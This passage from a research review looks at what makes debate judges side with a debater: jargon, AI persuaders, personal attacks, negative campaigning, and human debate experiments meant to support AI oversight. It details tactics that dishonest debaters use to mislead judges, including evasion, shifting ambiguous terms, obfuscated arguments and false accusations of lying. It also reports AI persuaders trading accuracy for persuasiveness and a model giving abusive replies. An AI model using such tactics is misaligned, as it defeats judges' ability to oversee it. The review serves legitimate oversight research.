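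This suggests one way jargon could help the wrong answer more than the right one. A dishonest debater often has to get from true facts to a false conclusion, and technical wording could hide the missing step. But Cruz and Lombrozo measured how satisfying people found an explanation, not whether they believed it over a rival's.

Research on misinformation examines belief more directly. *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?* (2026) tested false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified organisms on 900 adults in Singapore. Scientific-looking content made the claims seem more credible and the risks greater, although the effects were generally limited. Accusing the authorities of censorship made the claims less credible. In interviews for *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation*, one older adult had believed that sunscreen causes breast cancer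 because the speaker "named the chemicals that were in the sunscreen". Technical words made another want to look them up.

There is also evidence that jargon backfires. In Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, the researcher Shulman reports that easier text persuades people more and increases their support for the technologies it describes. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that jargon didn't hurt communicators' credibility or perceived expertise, but that avoiding it made them seem more honest and well-meaning. These findings may be compatible with Cruz and Lombrozo's. If an explanation is complete, jargon only makes it harder to read, so jargon may hurt the debater with the better case most.

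Cruz and Lombrozo also found that people who tried to produce their own explanation became less impressed by poor explanations that contained jargon, and more accurately judged their own ability to explain. A debate judge could similarly try to restate an argument in plain words before giving it weight.

### What makes AI persuaders effective

AI systems can persuade people even when they have no reputation to draw on. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The training and prompting methods worked by getting models to use more information, but where they increased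 persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with either an AI model or a person, without knowing which. They rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat on an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

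The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of extra coaching. These limits also cut the models' checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

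Confident language doesn't explain the result, since the models used fewer intensifying words than people did, though they also hedged less. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information and didn't test the effect of claiming expertise, so the study didn't compare information with credentials. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made fewer than five, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down models, which made 12.

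This does not mean that people weighed all this information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong. Petty and colleagues had raised the same objection to Chaiken's 1980 experiment, in which people who cared about an issue changed their minds more after reading six arguments than after reading two. Those readers could have just sided with the longer list, so Petty and colleagues used eight arguments in both of their versions.

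The accuracy results also suggest that participants weren't checking much. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so an AI doesn't have to be inaccurate to be persuasive, but these participants would have given it little reason to be accurate.

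### What carries over to a debate judge

Paying a judge for accuracy should reduce the effect of credentials when the evidence is clear. It probably helps much less when the judge can't interpret the evidence. The jurors in Cooper and colleagues' study, for example, couldn't have worked out what "hepatomegalocytosis" means by trying harder. Verified quotes have the same limitation, because a judge who is shown a paragraph of technical prose instead of a number on a data sheet may still have to trust a debater's account of it.

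In most of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the credential, so participants had little reason to doubt it. A debater, by contrast, has an obvious motive to claim expertise, and a judge who keeps this in mind may discount the claim heavily. Experiments on jargon in AI debates and research on whether AI judges defer to authority bear more directly on how judges treat such claims.

Most of the experiments measured opinions on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether seniors should take an exam. They therefore show that cues can change people's opinions, the first of the four questions, but not how often cues lead people to the wrong answer. They also rarely tested a cue against a specific rebuttal. Nobody told the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study which of the 37 claims were false, whereas a debater would have a strong reason to point them out.

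Debate can also limit the advantage of volume by giving both sides the same number of words. But a debater still gains by fitting many claims into that limit if the judge counts them without checking. This could favor the dishonest debater, who can invent a claim in one sentence that takes three to refute. An honest debater who answers every claim would run out of space, and one who answers only the most important claims risks the judge treating the rest as conceded.

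## What persuasion research finds about attacking an opponent

A debater who has no room to answer every claim can attack the person making them instead. If the judge decides that Bob is careless, the judge will give less weight to all of his claims, including the ones Alice didn't answer. Whether an attack works depends partly on the outcome measured. It can lower people's opinion of the target, lower their belief in what the target said, or change which side they choose. The choice of side decides a debate, but most experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes.

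### Attacks on scientists

To measure belief, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, gave 439 American college students scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that the students would not already have firm views about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez said that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each student saw six claims without criticism and six followed by a sentence criticising the research, the researcher or both. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose), after instructions to judge whether it was true and not what they thought of the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

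The table shows how many points each criticism lowered belief on the six-point scale, compared with the average rating of the same claims without criticism.

| Target of the attack | What readers learned about Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | His study had no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Evidence and integrity | He fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
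| Integrity | He fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Integrity | The powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Competence | His degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Competence | Many researchers in his field think he is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Attacks on integrity worked about as well as attacks on the evidence, although Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than purely personal attacks. Neither attack on competence had a statistically significant effect. Alleging that the data behind the claim were fabricated did no more damage than alleging that a control group was left out. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a second criticism adds little once the first has destroyed most of a reader's trust.

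The charge of sloppiness may have had a small effect. Among the students, it missed significance only because the researchers used a stricter threshold to account for running six tests. Pooling the two samples gives a drop of about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the drop from criticising the evidence.

This is the best available evidence that competence attacks are weak, but the accusations weren't equally well supported. In the fabrication cases, readers learned that investigators from the National Science Foundation's ethics committee had found the misconduct, while the charge of sloppiness rested on the opinion of unnamed colleagues. Readers may have cared more about how well supported the accusation was than about whether it concerned integrity or competence, and a documented series of botched experiments might have hurt Dr. Martinez more. But the questionnaire stated every accusation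 as fact, and the same words from a rival with an obvious motive would probably have had less effect.

Participants also saw no defence of Dr. Martinez and no competing claim, so they never had to choose a winner. Still, belief may well carry over to choices in simple cases. Barnes and colleagues used this rating scale because, in one of their earlier experiments, people's choice of a prescription drug had followed the same pattern as their ratings.

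If the results apply to debate, a debater would do better to call the opponent dishonest than incompetent. Accusing the opponent of bias should have little effect, since both debaters want to win, but accusing them of fabrication could do real damage unless the accusation concerns something the judge can check.

However, incompetence can damage credibility more than dishonesty does. In *The Curious Case of Courtroom Liars' Credibility*, Lassetter, Tenney and colleagues (2021) ran three studies in which 1,196 people read about witnesses who had either lied about an incident or mixed up what had happened. In a courtroom setting, participants found the liars more credible than the confused witnesses, although the effect may not extend to every context. Perhaps readers assume that a liar knows the truth and has a reason for departing from it, whereas a confused witness could be wrong about anything.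 A judge who thinks this way would take a charge of confusion more seriously than Barnes and colleagues' readers did.

### Witnesses under cross-examination

In a trial, unlike in a questionnaire, the attack comes from someone who wants to win. Ziskin, a critic of psychological testimony, thought lawyers could devastate a mental health expert's credibility, and advised them to question the expert's training, diagnoses, clinical judgment and conditions for examining the defendant. Rogers, Bagby and Perera (1993), in *Can Ziskin Withstand His Own Criticisms?*, tested this advice on 350 people using a shortened transcript of an insanity trial, and the results did not support his claims. Rogers and colleagues accept that this doesn't disprove his approach, and a cross-examination may well be less damaging when people read it in a short transcript than when they watch it.

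Innuendo can still hurt an expert. Mock jurors who read an account of a rape trial found an expert less credible when the cross-examiner's question implied something bad about the expert's reputation, even if the expert denied it or the court upheld an objection to the question. The same kind of question about the victim didn't lower the victim's credibility. Experts may be more vulnerable because jurors rely so heavily on their standing, but then Ziskin's questions about training should have worked too. Both results concern people's opinion of the witness, so neither establishes how often such questions change a verdict.

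Catching a witness in a specific mistake seems to work more reliably, especially if the witness had sounded sure. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 2007) found that an error did more damage to witnesses who had been confident about it than to those who had not. Jarrett (*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 2007) describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. When the witness made no error, students found one who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubts. When the witness wrongly said that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said, students found the confident witness less credible than the doubtful one.

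The second experiment was closer to a debate. In it, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. At first, the readers found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

Students in the first experiment also gave a verdict. They were as likely to convict when the prosecution witness made the mistake but had admitted doubts as when the witness was confident and made no mistake. With about a dozen students per version, though, the experiment could have missed quite a large difference.

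Tenney and colleagues think that people judge a witness's calibration, meaning how well the witness's confidence matches their accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this in two further experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. Whom people believed depended on whether a witness had good reason to believe their own testimony, not on confidence or accuracy alone. In the Venus debate, a judge who reasons this way might forgive Bob for misreading a row that the data sheet labels only "length of day", but not for misreading one with a clear label.

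This helps honest debaters up to a point, because a dishonest debater who states a falsehood with great confidence has more to lose if the opponent exposes it. Exposing it requires an objection that the judge can check. But what the car accident witnesses had been doing earlier in the day had little to do with the accident. A debater could similarly use a trivial slip to discredit an opponent who is right about the question. A rule against unsupported accusations wouldn't stop this, because each slip would be real and easy to verify.

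Judging a speaker's calibration also takes effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment in which two witnesses each made one accurate and one inaccurate statement. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later trusted the second witness, but adults who had to do another mentally demanding task at the same time trusted the one who was always confident, as five- and six-year-olds did. A judge struggling to follow a long technical debate may likewise fail to penalise a debater for being confidently wrong.

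### Negative campaigning

Voters, like debate judges, choose between the attacker and the target. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combined 294 findings from 111 studies that compared negative advertisements or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, corrected for sampling and measurement error.

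| Outcome | Number of findings | Effect of negative campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the target | 31 | Down 0.14 |
| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | Down 0.21 |
| Opinion of the attacker relative to the target | 10 | Down 0.13 (not significant) |
| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | Down 0.02 (not significant) |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | Down 0.04 (not significant) |

Attacks lowered people's opinion of both the target and the attacker. The two averages don't reliably show who loses more, because many of the findings behind them come from different studies, and the ten findings that compare the two candidates directly vary too much to settle the question. Only 12 of the 43 findings on voting favored the attacker. Yet people found negative advertisements somewhat easier to remember than positive ones and learned slightly more about the campaign from them. A debate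 judge might similarly remember an insult better than anything else in the transcript and still vote against the debater who made it.

No later meta-analysis appears to have replaced this one. In *Why We Need to Pay Attention (Again) to Negative Campaigning*, Nai still calls it authoritative and describes the electoral effects as weak at best, but questions whether all attacks should be treated alike. Some are much harsher than others, and many frighten or anger people, which makes it hard to tell whether the attack or the emotion had the effect. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* adds that any effects on vote choice tend to fade, and that fact-checking works well against attacks based on misinformation.

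An average near zero could hide attacks that work well and others that backfire. In *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025) compared personal attacks with attacks on policy. They showed 1,664 people in Britain campaign leaflets from two invented candidates, one Labour and one Conservative. Every version of the challenger's leaflet praised the challenger, and some also attacked the incumbent's policies, personal background or both. Respondents saw all of the attacks as negative, and the personal ones as more negative. Personal attacks lowered opinions of the attacker but not of the target, and may even have raised opinions of the target. Policy attacks had little effect on opinions of either candidate.

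The attacker lost the most support among people who backed no party or a party other than Labour or the Conservatives. These respondents are the most like a debate judge, who normally starts with no stake in either side. But the personal attacks were modelled on real leaflets that portray opponents as members of an out-of-touch elite, which is a different criticism from incompetence.

*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) measures how an attack affected votes in a 2015 race for mayor in the Italian town of Cava de' Tirreni. One challenger's volunteers canvassed a third of the 55 precincts with a positive message and another third with an attack on the incumbent, and skipped the rest. The attack raised the vote share of the third main candidate, who had played no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points. In an online experiment with invented candidates,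 the uninvolved candidate gained 17.1 points, the attacker lost considerable support, and the incumbent's support barely changed.

A debate has only two sides. When Galasso and colleagues ran the online experiment with two candidates instead of three, the attacker still lost support, but less than before. Apparently, some people who dislike an attack will still vote for the attacker if the only alternative is the candidate being attacked.

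### Why a worse opinion may not change the verdict

Galasso and colleagues use a simple model of voting that shows how an attack can damage its target without winning any votes. Suppose a voter prefers candidate A to candidate B by a margin s, and B attacks A. Let a be the resulting change in the voter's rating of A, and b the change in the rating of B. With only two candidates, the voter stays with A if

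s + a ≥ b

Suppose a voter rates A 1 point above B. If the attack lowers the voter's rating of A by 2 points and of B by 1.5, A still leads by 0.5 points, so the voter stays with A despite thinking much less of A than before. If B loses only 0.5 points, B leads by 0.5 and the voter switches. An experiment that measured only the voter's opinion of A would find the same 2-point drop in both cases.

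A debate judge who starts near 50% barely favors either side, so even a small difference between the two losses could decide the verdict. Party loyalty often keeps voters from changing their vote, so the weak effects of attacks on votes may understate how much an attack could move a judge.

Unlike voters, however, debate judges choose an answer rather than a person. Competence is a good reason to prefer one candidate for mayor over another, but when debaters are assigned sides, their competence isn't direct evidence of which answer is right. A careful judge should therefore respond less to competence attacks than a voter would, and should also be less inclined to punish the attacker. A judge can think Alice is rude and still conclude that her answer is correct, in which case the backlash that deters politicians wouldn't deter a debater. If judges do punish rudeness, they will sometimes punish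 an honest debater who has lost patience with an opponent's lies.

Evidence can also keep a judge's opinion of a debater from determining whether the judge believes his claims. For example, a judge who thinks Bob is careless can still trust his verified quotes. Even if the judge stops believing one of Bob's claims, Bob's other claims may be enough to support his answer.

Finally, an attack can shift the judge's belief without pushing it past the threshold that would change the verdict. Suppose an attack lowers the judge's probability for Bob's answer from 70% to 60%. Bob still wins, but under the log₂ p reward that Michael and colleagues used, Alice's score rises by log₂(0.4/0.3), or about 0.42 bits, and Bob's falls by about 0.22 bits. An experimenter who counted only verdicts would conclude that the attack had failed, while a training process that used this reward would reinforce it.

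### How people and models answer an attack

In most of these experiments the target never replied, but real opponents do, and a good reply might undo the damage or hurt the attacker instead. Gajewska and colleagues, whose formula for a speaker's credibility draws on Walton's theory, studied how people and language models reply to such attacks. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the target replied. They gave the same attacks to five language models and sorted all the replies into three types.

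A rebuttal disputes the accusation itself, as when Clinton answered the charge about her stamina by citing her travels. An undercutter accepts the accusation for the sake of argument but denies that it supports the conclusion. Clinton could have said, for example, that a president needs judgment more than stamina. A counterattack attacks the accuser's character. The human candidates used rebuttals 59% of the time, counterattacks 32% and undercutters 9%.

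The models mostly kept to the argument. When Gajewska and colleagues prompted them to answer as generic debaters, their responses averaged 67% rebuttals, 18% undercutters and 15% counterattacks. When each model instead played the candidate who had faced the original attack, with background from Wikipedia, rebuttals rose to 76% and undercutters fell to 7%, while counterattacks barely changed, at 17%.

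The averages combine very different rates for individual models. GPT 4.1 mini almost never counterattacked (3% as a generic debater and 2% in character). Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1 did so about a quarter of the time in both roles, fairly close to the human rate. The models' counterattacks were often abusive. For example, when Grok was playing one candidate and was accused of embarrassing women, it mocked a former Miss Universe for gaining weight.

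One human expert and two language models, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote with human oversight. Each model agreed reasonably well with the expert (a kappa of 0.62 for one and 0.63 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But both models were also among the five being tested, so they were partly classifying their own answers.

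Gajewska and colleagues see the models' restraint as a weakness. They argue that safety training has taught models to treat legitimate criticism of a person's character as abuse, leaving them with fewer strategies than human politicians have. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions that had no safety training. They also measured how often speakers used each type of reply, not whether it persuaded anyone. If counterattacks in a televised debate work like other negative campaigning, the models may have lost little by avoiding them. Politicians might counterattack in a third of their replies out of anger or habit, or because their supporters enjoy it.

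The experiment is also a limited guide to what AI debaters would do. Every exchange began with a personal attack, so the results don't show how often a model would attack first. Unlike debaters in training, the models had no judge to convince and no reward for winning.

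## What decided verdicts when people debated people

Researchers have run three sets of experiments in which people argued for opposing answers and a less informed person chose between them. None was designed to test competence attacks or credential appeals, but they offer some evidence on how debaters won. The largest includes transcripts, so we can look for both tactics in what the debaters wrote.

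### Evasion in the physics debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of physics debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, using its own members and some contractors. (Elizabeth Barnes of OpenAI is not the Barnes who studied attacks on scientists.) The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) One debater defended the right answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

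The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It set a high target because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and because a failure would show up quickly. Free-text debates fell far short of what the team wanted. The first judges were online workers, who seemed to rush. Later judges could question the debaters but still didn't decide reliably, even when they were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate.

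One reason was that honest debaters often couldn't get their opponents to commit to an answer. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density varied within the ice. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of their own, which gained time and changed the subject. Others ignored questions or called them too vague to answer, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

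Dishonest debaters also exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the combined displacement of the ice and air would, but that doesn't happen. Whichever step the honest debater challenged, the dishonest one could switch to the meaning that made it true, and this is hard to explain to a judge in a couple of hundred characters.

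The most general problem was that dishonest debaters could control the framing. They often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. When they did this convincingly, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking that account, and Barnes and colleagues thought this went worse than when the honest debater presented a positive case. The researchers therefore changed the format so that both sides had to present a case, and later added cross-examination and a way of narrowing the debate to a single disputed claim. If they are right about framing, a good explanation may help an honest debater more than even a sound objection, and a turn spent on the opponent's competence doesn't give the judge an explanation or an objection to the argument.

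These observations don't include counts of how often each tactic won. They also don't mention insults or claims of expertise, but that is only weak evidence that such tactics don't work. The debaters were mostly colleagues looking for flaws in the rules, and in one debate Barnes played both sides, so there was no separate opponent to insult. Pretending not to understand a question may also work partly as an implied attack on the opponent's competence, since the judge could conclude that the question was muddled.

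Barnes said in 2021 on Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, that closer reading wouldn't have solved the problem. If two physicists are discussing something you don't understand at all, and each says the other's argument has a flaw, you can't tell which flaw to ask about. A judge in that position has a reason to decide by who seems more capable.

### Arguments too large to check

Structured debates made evasion harder, but Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can still often build an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither side can find.

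They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that isn't prime but that nobody has factored. Suppose a dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. This trick is probably too obvious to fool a judge. The general method is to choose a subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these steps is false, but the dishonest debater doesn't know which either.

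Each step can then be split in the same way. Barnes and Christiano work out a version in formal logic where two rounds of splitting produce four steps. Exactly one step is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds would produce 1,024 steps, and a judge who checked ten at random would have about a 1% chance of finding the false one.

The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. In one partly worked-out honest argument about physics, the largest disagreement over any of the smallest steps was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

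This seems likely to make the honest debater look incompetent, though Barnes and Christiano don't discuss that effect. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and believes that a good debater would find the flaw in 80% of flawed arguments and would never find one in a sound argument. When the honest debater can't name a wrong step, the likelihood ratio in favor of the flawed argument is 1/0.2 = 5, and the judge becomes 83% confident that the argument is sound. If debaters actually find the flaw in only 1% of arguments like this, the ratio should be 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and the judge's confidence should stay near 50%.

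The dishonest debater could encourage this mistake by saying that anyone who understood physics would have found the error by now. The judge can confirm that the opponent hasn't named an error, so the attack resembles an objection that the judge can check. But the inference depends on how often competent, honest debaters fail in the same way, which the judge can't learn from the transcript. The honest debater could also lose without seeming incompetent, because the OpenAI rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

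Obfuscated arguments may also push honest debaters toward credential appeals. Experts often trust a conclusion because of experience they can't turn into steps a layperson could verify. In the discussion under *Debate update*, one reply gives the example of someone who has done a lot of physics problems and feels that a certain approach will get messy. That feeling may be the expert's real reason, and a good one, but an expert who cites it is asking the judge to trust their experience, which a dishonest debater can also do.

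It is unclear how common the problem is. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had written and reviewed a number of such arguments, and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, which were about stories the debaters could quote.

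### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues summarise two earlier studies, published by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, in which debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Judges answered hard reading comprehension questions about a long passage that they could look at for only 90 seconds. In one study each side gave a single argument, and in the other the debaters could also refute each other once.

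Michael and colleagues suspect the judges may have learned enough from skimming the passage that they paid little attention to the arguments. If so, the null results are weak evidence about any tactic, because a judge who ignores the debaters won't be swayed by their insults. The debaters also knew they would face at most one refutation, so they had less reason to avoid claims they couldn't defend.

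Michael and colleagues changed both of these features in 2023. Their judges saw only the verified quotes from the story that debaters chose to show them, and could keep asking for more rounds. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The stories were old science fiction and averaged about 27,700 characters. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotes. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had got right with unlimited time.

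| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quoted text per round, in characters | 362 | 402 |
| Share of the story that the judge saw | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges could probably have reached at most about 92.5% accuracy, since some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The difference between debate and consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and adjusting for who was judging left the p-value just under 0.05. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the debates began in February and the consultancies only in June, after some of the participants had changed. Accuracy varied a lot between judges. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was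 right at least 90% of the time. Even so, when judges were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

Consultants showed judges more of the story than debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Their overall accuracy with consultants was 74%. About half the consultants were dishonest, and these deceived judges 40% of the time, which implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues think consultants quote so much because their claims are weak evidence by themselves. In a debate, a claim becomes more believable if the opponent can't refute it.

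One question, used in both formats, shows how a dishonest consultant could win with genuine quotes. It asked why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The wrong answer was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans, and Pashkov does tell the Cubans that he favors "any disturbance close to the United States". The consultant quoted this remark repeatedly over eleven turns, and the judge ended up assigning a 60% probability to the wrong answer. In the debate, the honest debater quoted a later passage that the consultant never had to mention, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car to frame them. After three rounds, the judge assigned a 99% probability to the right answer.

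The researchers also had GPT-4 argue in both formats, and judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 used fewer than half as many new quotes per round as people did. These sessions are poorly suited to studying displays of expertise, because the prompt told the model not to waste words trying to "sound" smart.

### Why judges got debates wrong

Michael and colleagues assigned one or more explanations to each human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. They report percentages, which fit totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and the table adds case counts based on those totals.

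| Explanation | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't present important evidence when needed | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% (5) | 0% |
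| Judge misunderstood the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Judge decided on superficial behavior | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Honest debater said something false and got caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0% |
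| Debate was hard to follow | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |

Most of the common explanations concern evidence and attention. This is somewhat encouraging, since better debaters should use evidence better and more patient judges should miss less of it. The two explanations closest to this report's subject, superficial behavior and rhetoric, apply to at most five of the 24 debates. In consultancies, where nobody else could supply the missing passages, hidden evidence was by far the biggest problem.

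No tag covers attacks on the opponent, so a competence attack that worked might have been tagged as rhetoric, as superficial behavior or not at all. The tag for superficial behavior is labeled "Overweights honest debater style", which suggests that some judges trusted a manner they had come to associate with honesty.

We also can't use the tags to work out how often debaters tried a tactic, because the researchers tagged only debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Suppose a debater insulted the opponent in two of the 24 wrongly decided debates. Whether insults are a problem depends on how many of the 130 correctly decided debates also contained one. The table below shows the calculation for three invented totals.

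| Debates with an insult | Wrong verdicts with an insult | Wrong verdicts without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 13 | 15% | 16% |
| 40 | 5% | 19% |

The same two cases are therefore consistent with insults misleading judges badly, making no difference, or even accompanying better verdicts. Two cases are also too few to estimate precisely what share of wrong verdicts is due to rhetoric and style. Even if the 24 wrong verdicts were a random sample of all those that such debates would produce, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%.

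Some judges must also have reached the right answer for a bad reason. In a debate about a story called *The Princess and the Physicist*, the dishonest debater gave up arguing and asked the judge for a vote "because it would make me happy", with emojis. The judge then went from 75% to 99% for the right answer and complained that the emojis were annoying, "even if B's the honest debater". By the judge's own account, the debater's manner affected the verdict, but the verdict was correct, so it never received a tag.

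Finding the cause of a wrong verdict is harder still. The 24 debates have 58 tags, more than two each on average, and the table doesn't show which problem mattered most. An insult could also cause a problem that has a different tag. If it makes the judge expect nonsense from the honest debater, the judge may skim that debater's next turn and miss a clear argument. A researcher reading the transcript would see only inattention.

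### Honest debaters accused of lying

Michael and colleagues found that judges usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, even without instructions to punish lies heavily. Dishonest debaters therefore had a reason to accuse their opponents of lying, and sometimes they convinced the judge.

In the debate about the story *Jupiter's Joke*, the honest debater wrote that a stolen set of emeralds was already on Jupiter. The dishonest debater quoted a line that put the emeralds on Mars and told the judge the opponent had lied. The honest debater admitted having read the story too quickly but said the mistake didn't help the other side's answer. That seems right, because the question was about the meaning of the title. But the judge had already suspected the honest debater of using a quote misleadingly. The judge called this the second "flat-out lie", felt comfortable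 deciding "just for that fact alone", and put 90% on the wrong answer.

The judge also complained that neither side had shown evidence of a joke, so the accusation may not have been the only reason for the verdict. Still, the case resembles the experiments in which a witness's mistake about something irrelevant damaged their testimony. The quote proved that the honest debater had made an error, but not that the error was deliberate. The accusation of lying probably did more damage than an accusation of carelessness would have, as it did in the study of attacks on scientists.

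Sometimes the accusation of lying was true. In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the honest debater, who was defending the view that a woman called Evelyn had fooled an enemy officer, lied about the story by claiming that another woman had shot Evelyn's father. Evelyn had shot him herself. The judge first put 75% on the right answer, but noted that each debater was accusing the other of lying and asked for another round. Later, the dishonest debater accused the opponent of trying to "muddle the debate", and the honest debater made the same charge in reply, so these remarks cancel out. The judge decided by asking who had been on the balcony where the shooting took place, found no evidence of a second woman there, and put 99% on the wrong answer.

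Asking for evidence was a sensible way to decide between the accusations, and the judge correctly identified the lie. But the judge inferred too much about the answer from that lie. Honest debaters may lie less often than dishonest ones, but if they lie at all, catching a debater in a lie doesn't justify 99% confidence about which answer is right.

### Competence attacks in the transcripts

Michael and colleagues published five randomly chosen human debates in full, as well as several they picked because they were interesting. Three of the five random debates contain a remark aimed at the opponent's credibility. One is the accusation of lying about the emeralds. In another, the emoji debate, the dishonest debater warned the judge in advance to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quote from the other side because it would probably lack context. The judge still gave the honest debater 75%.

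The third is the clearest competence attack, and it came from an honest debater. In a debate about the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo*, the debater found a sentence that stated the right answer almost word for word, and the judge put 85% on that answer. In the next turn, the debater called the opponent's speech "lowkey hilarious" and told the judge to doubt "anything B says". The judge moved to 91%, and to 99% a round later, citing the opponent's lack of textual evidence.

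Under the log₂ p reward, the move from 85% to 91% raised the reward by about 0.1 bits. The mockery probably accounted for less than that, because the same turn included the accurate objection that the opponent's quotes contained only names. The judge could see the quotes and check this. The insult came after the evidence had nearly settled the debate, and if it had any effect, it helped the right answer.

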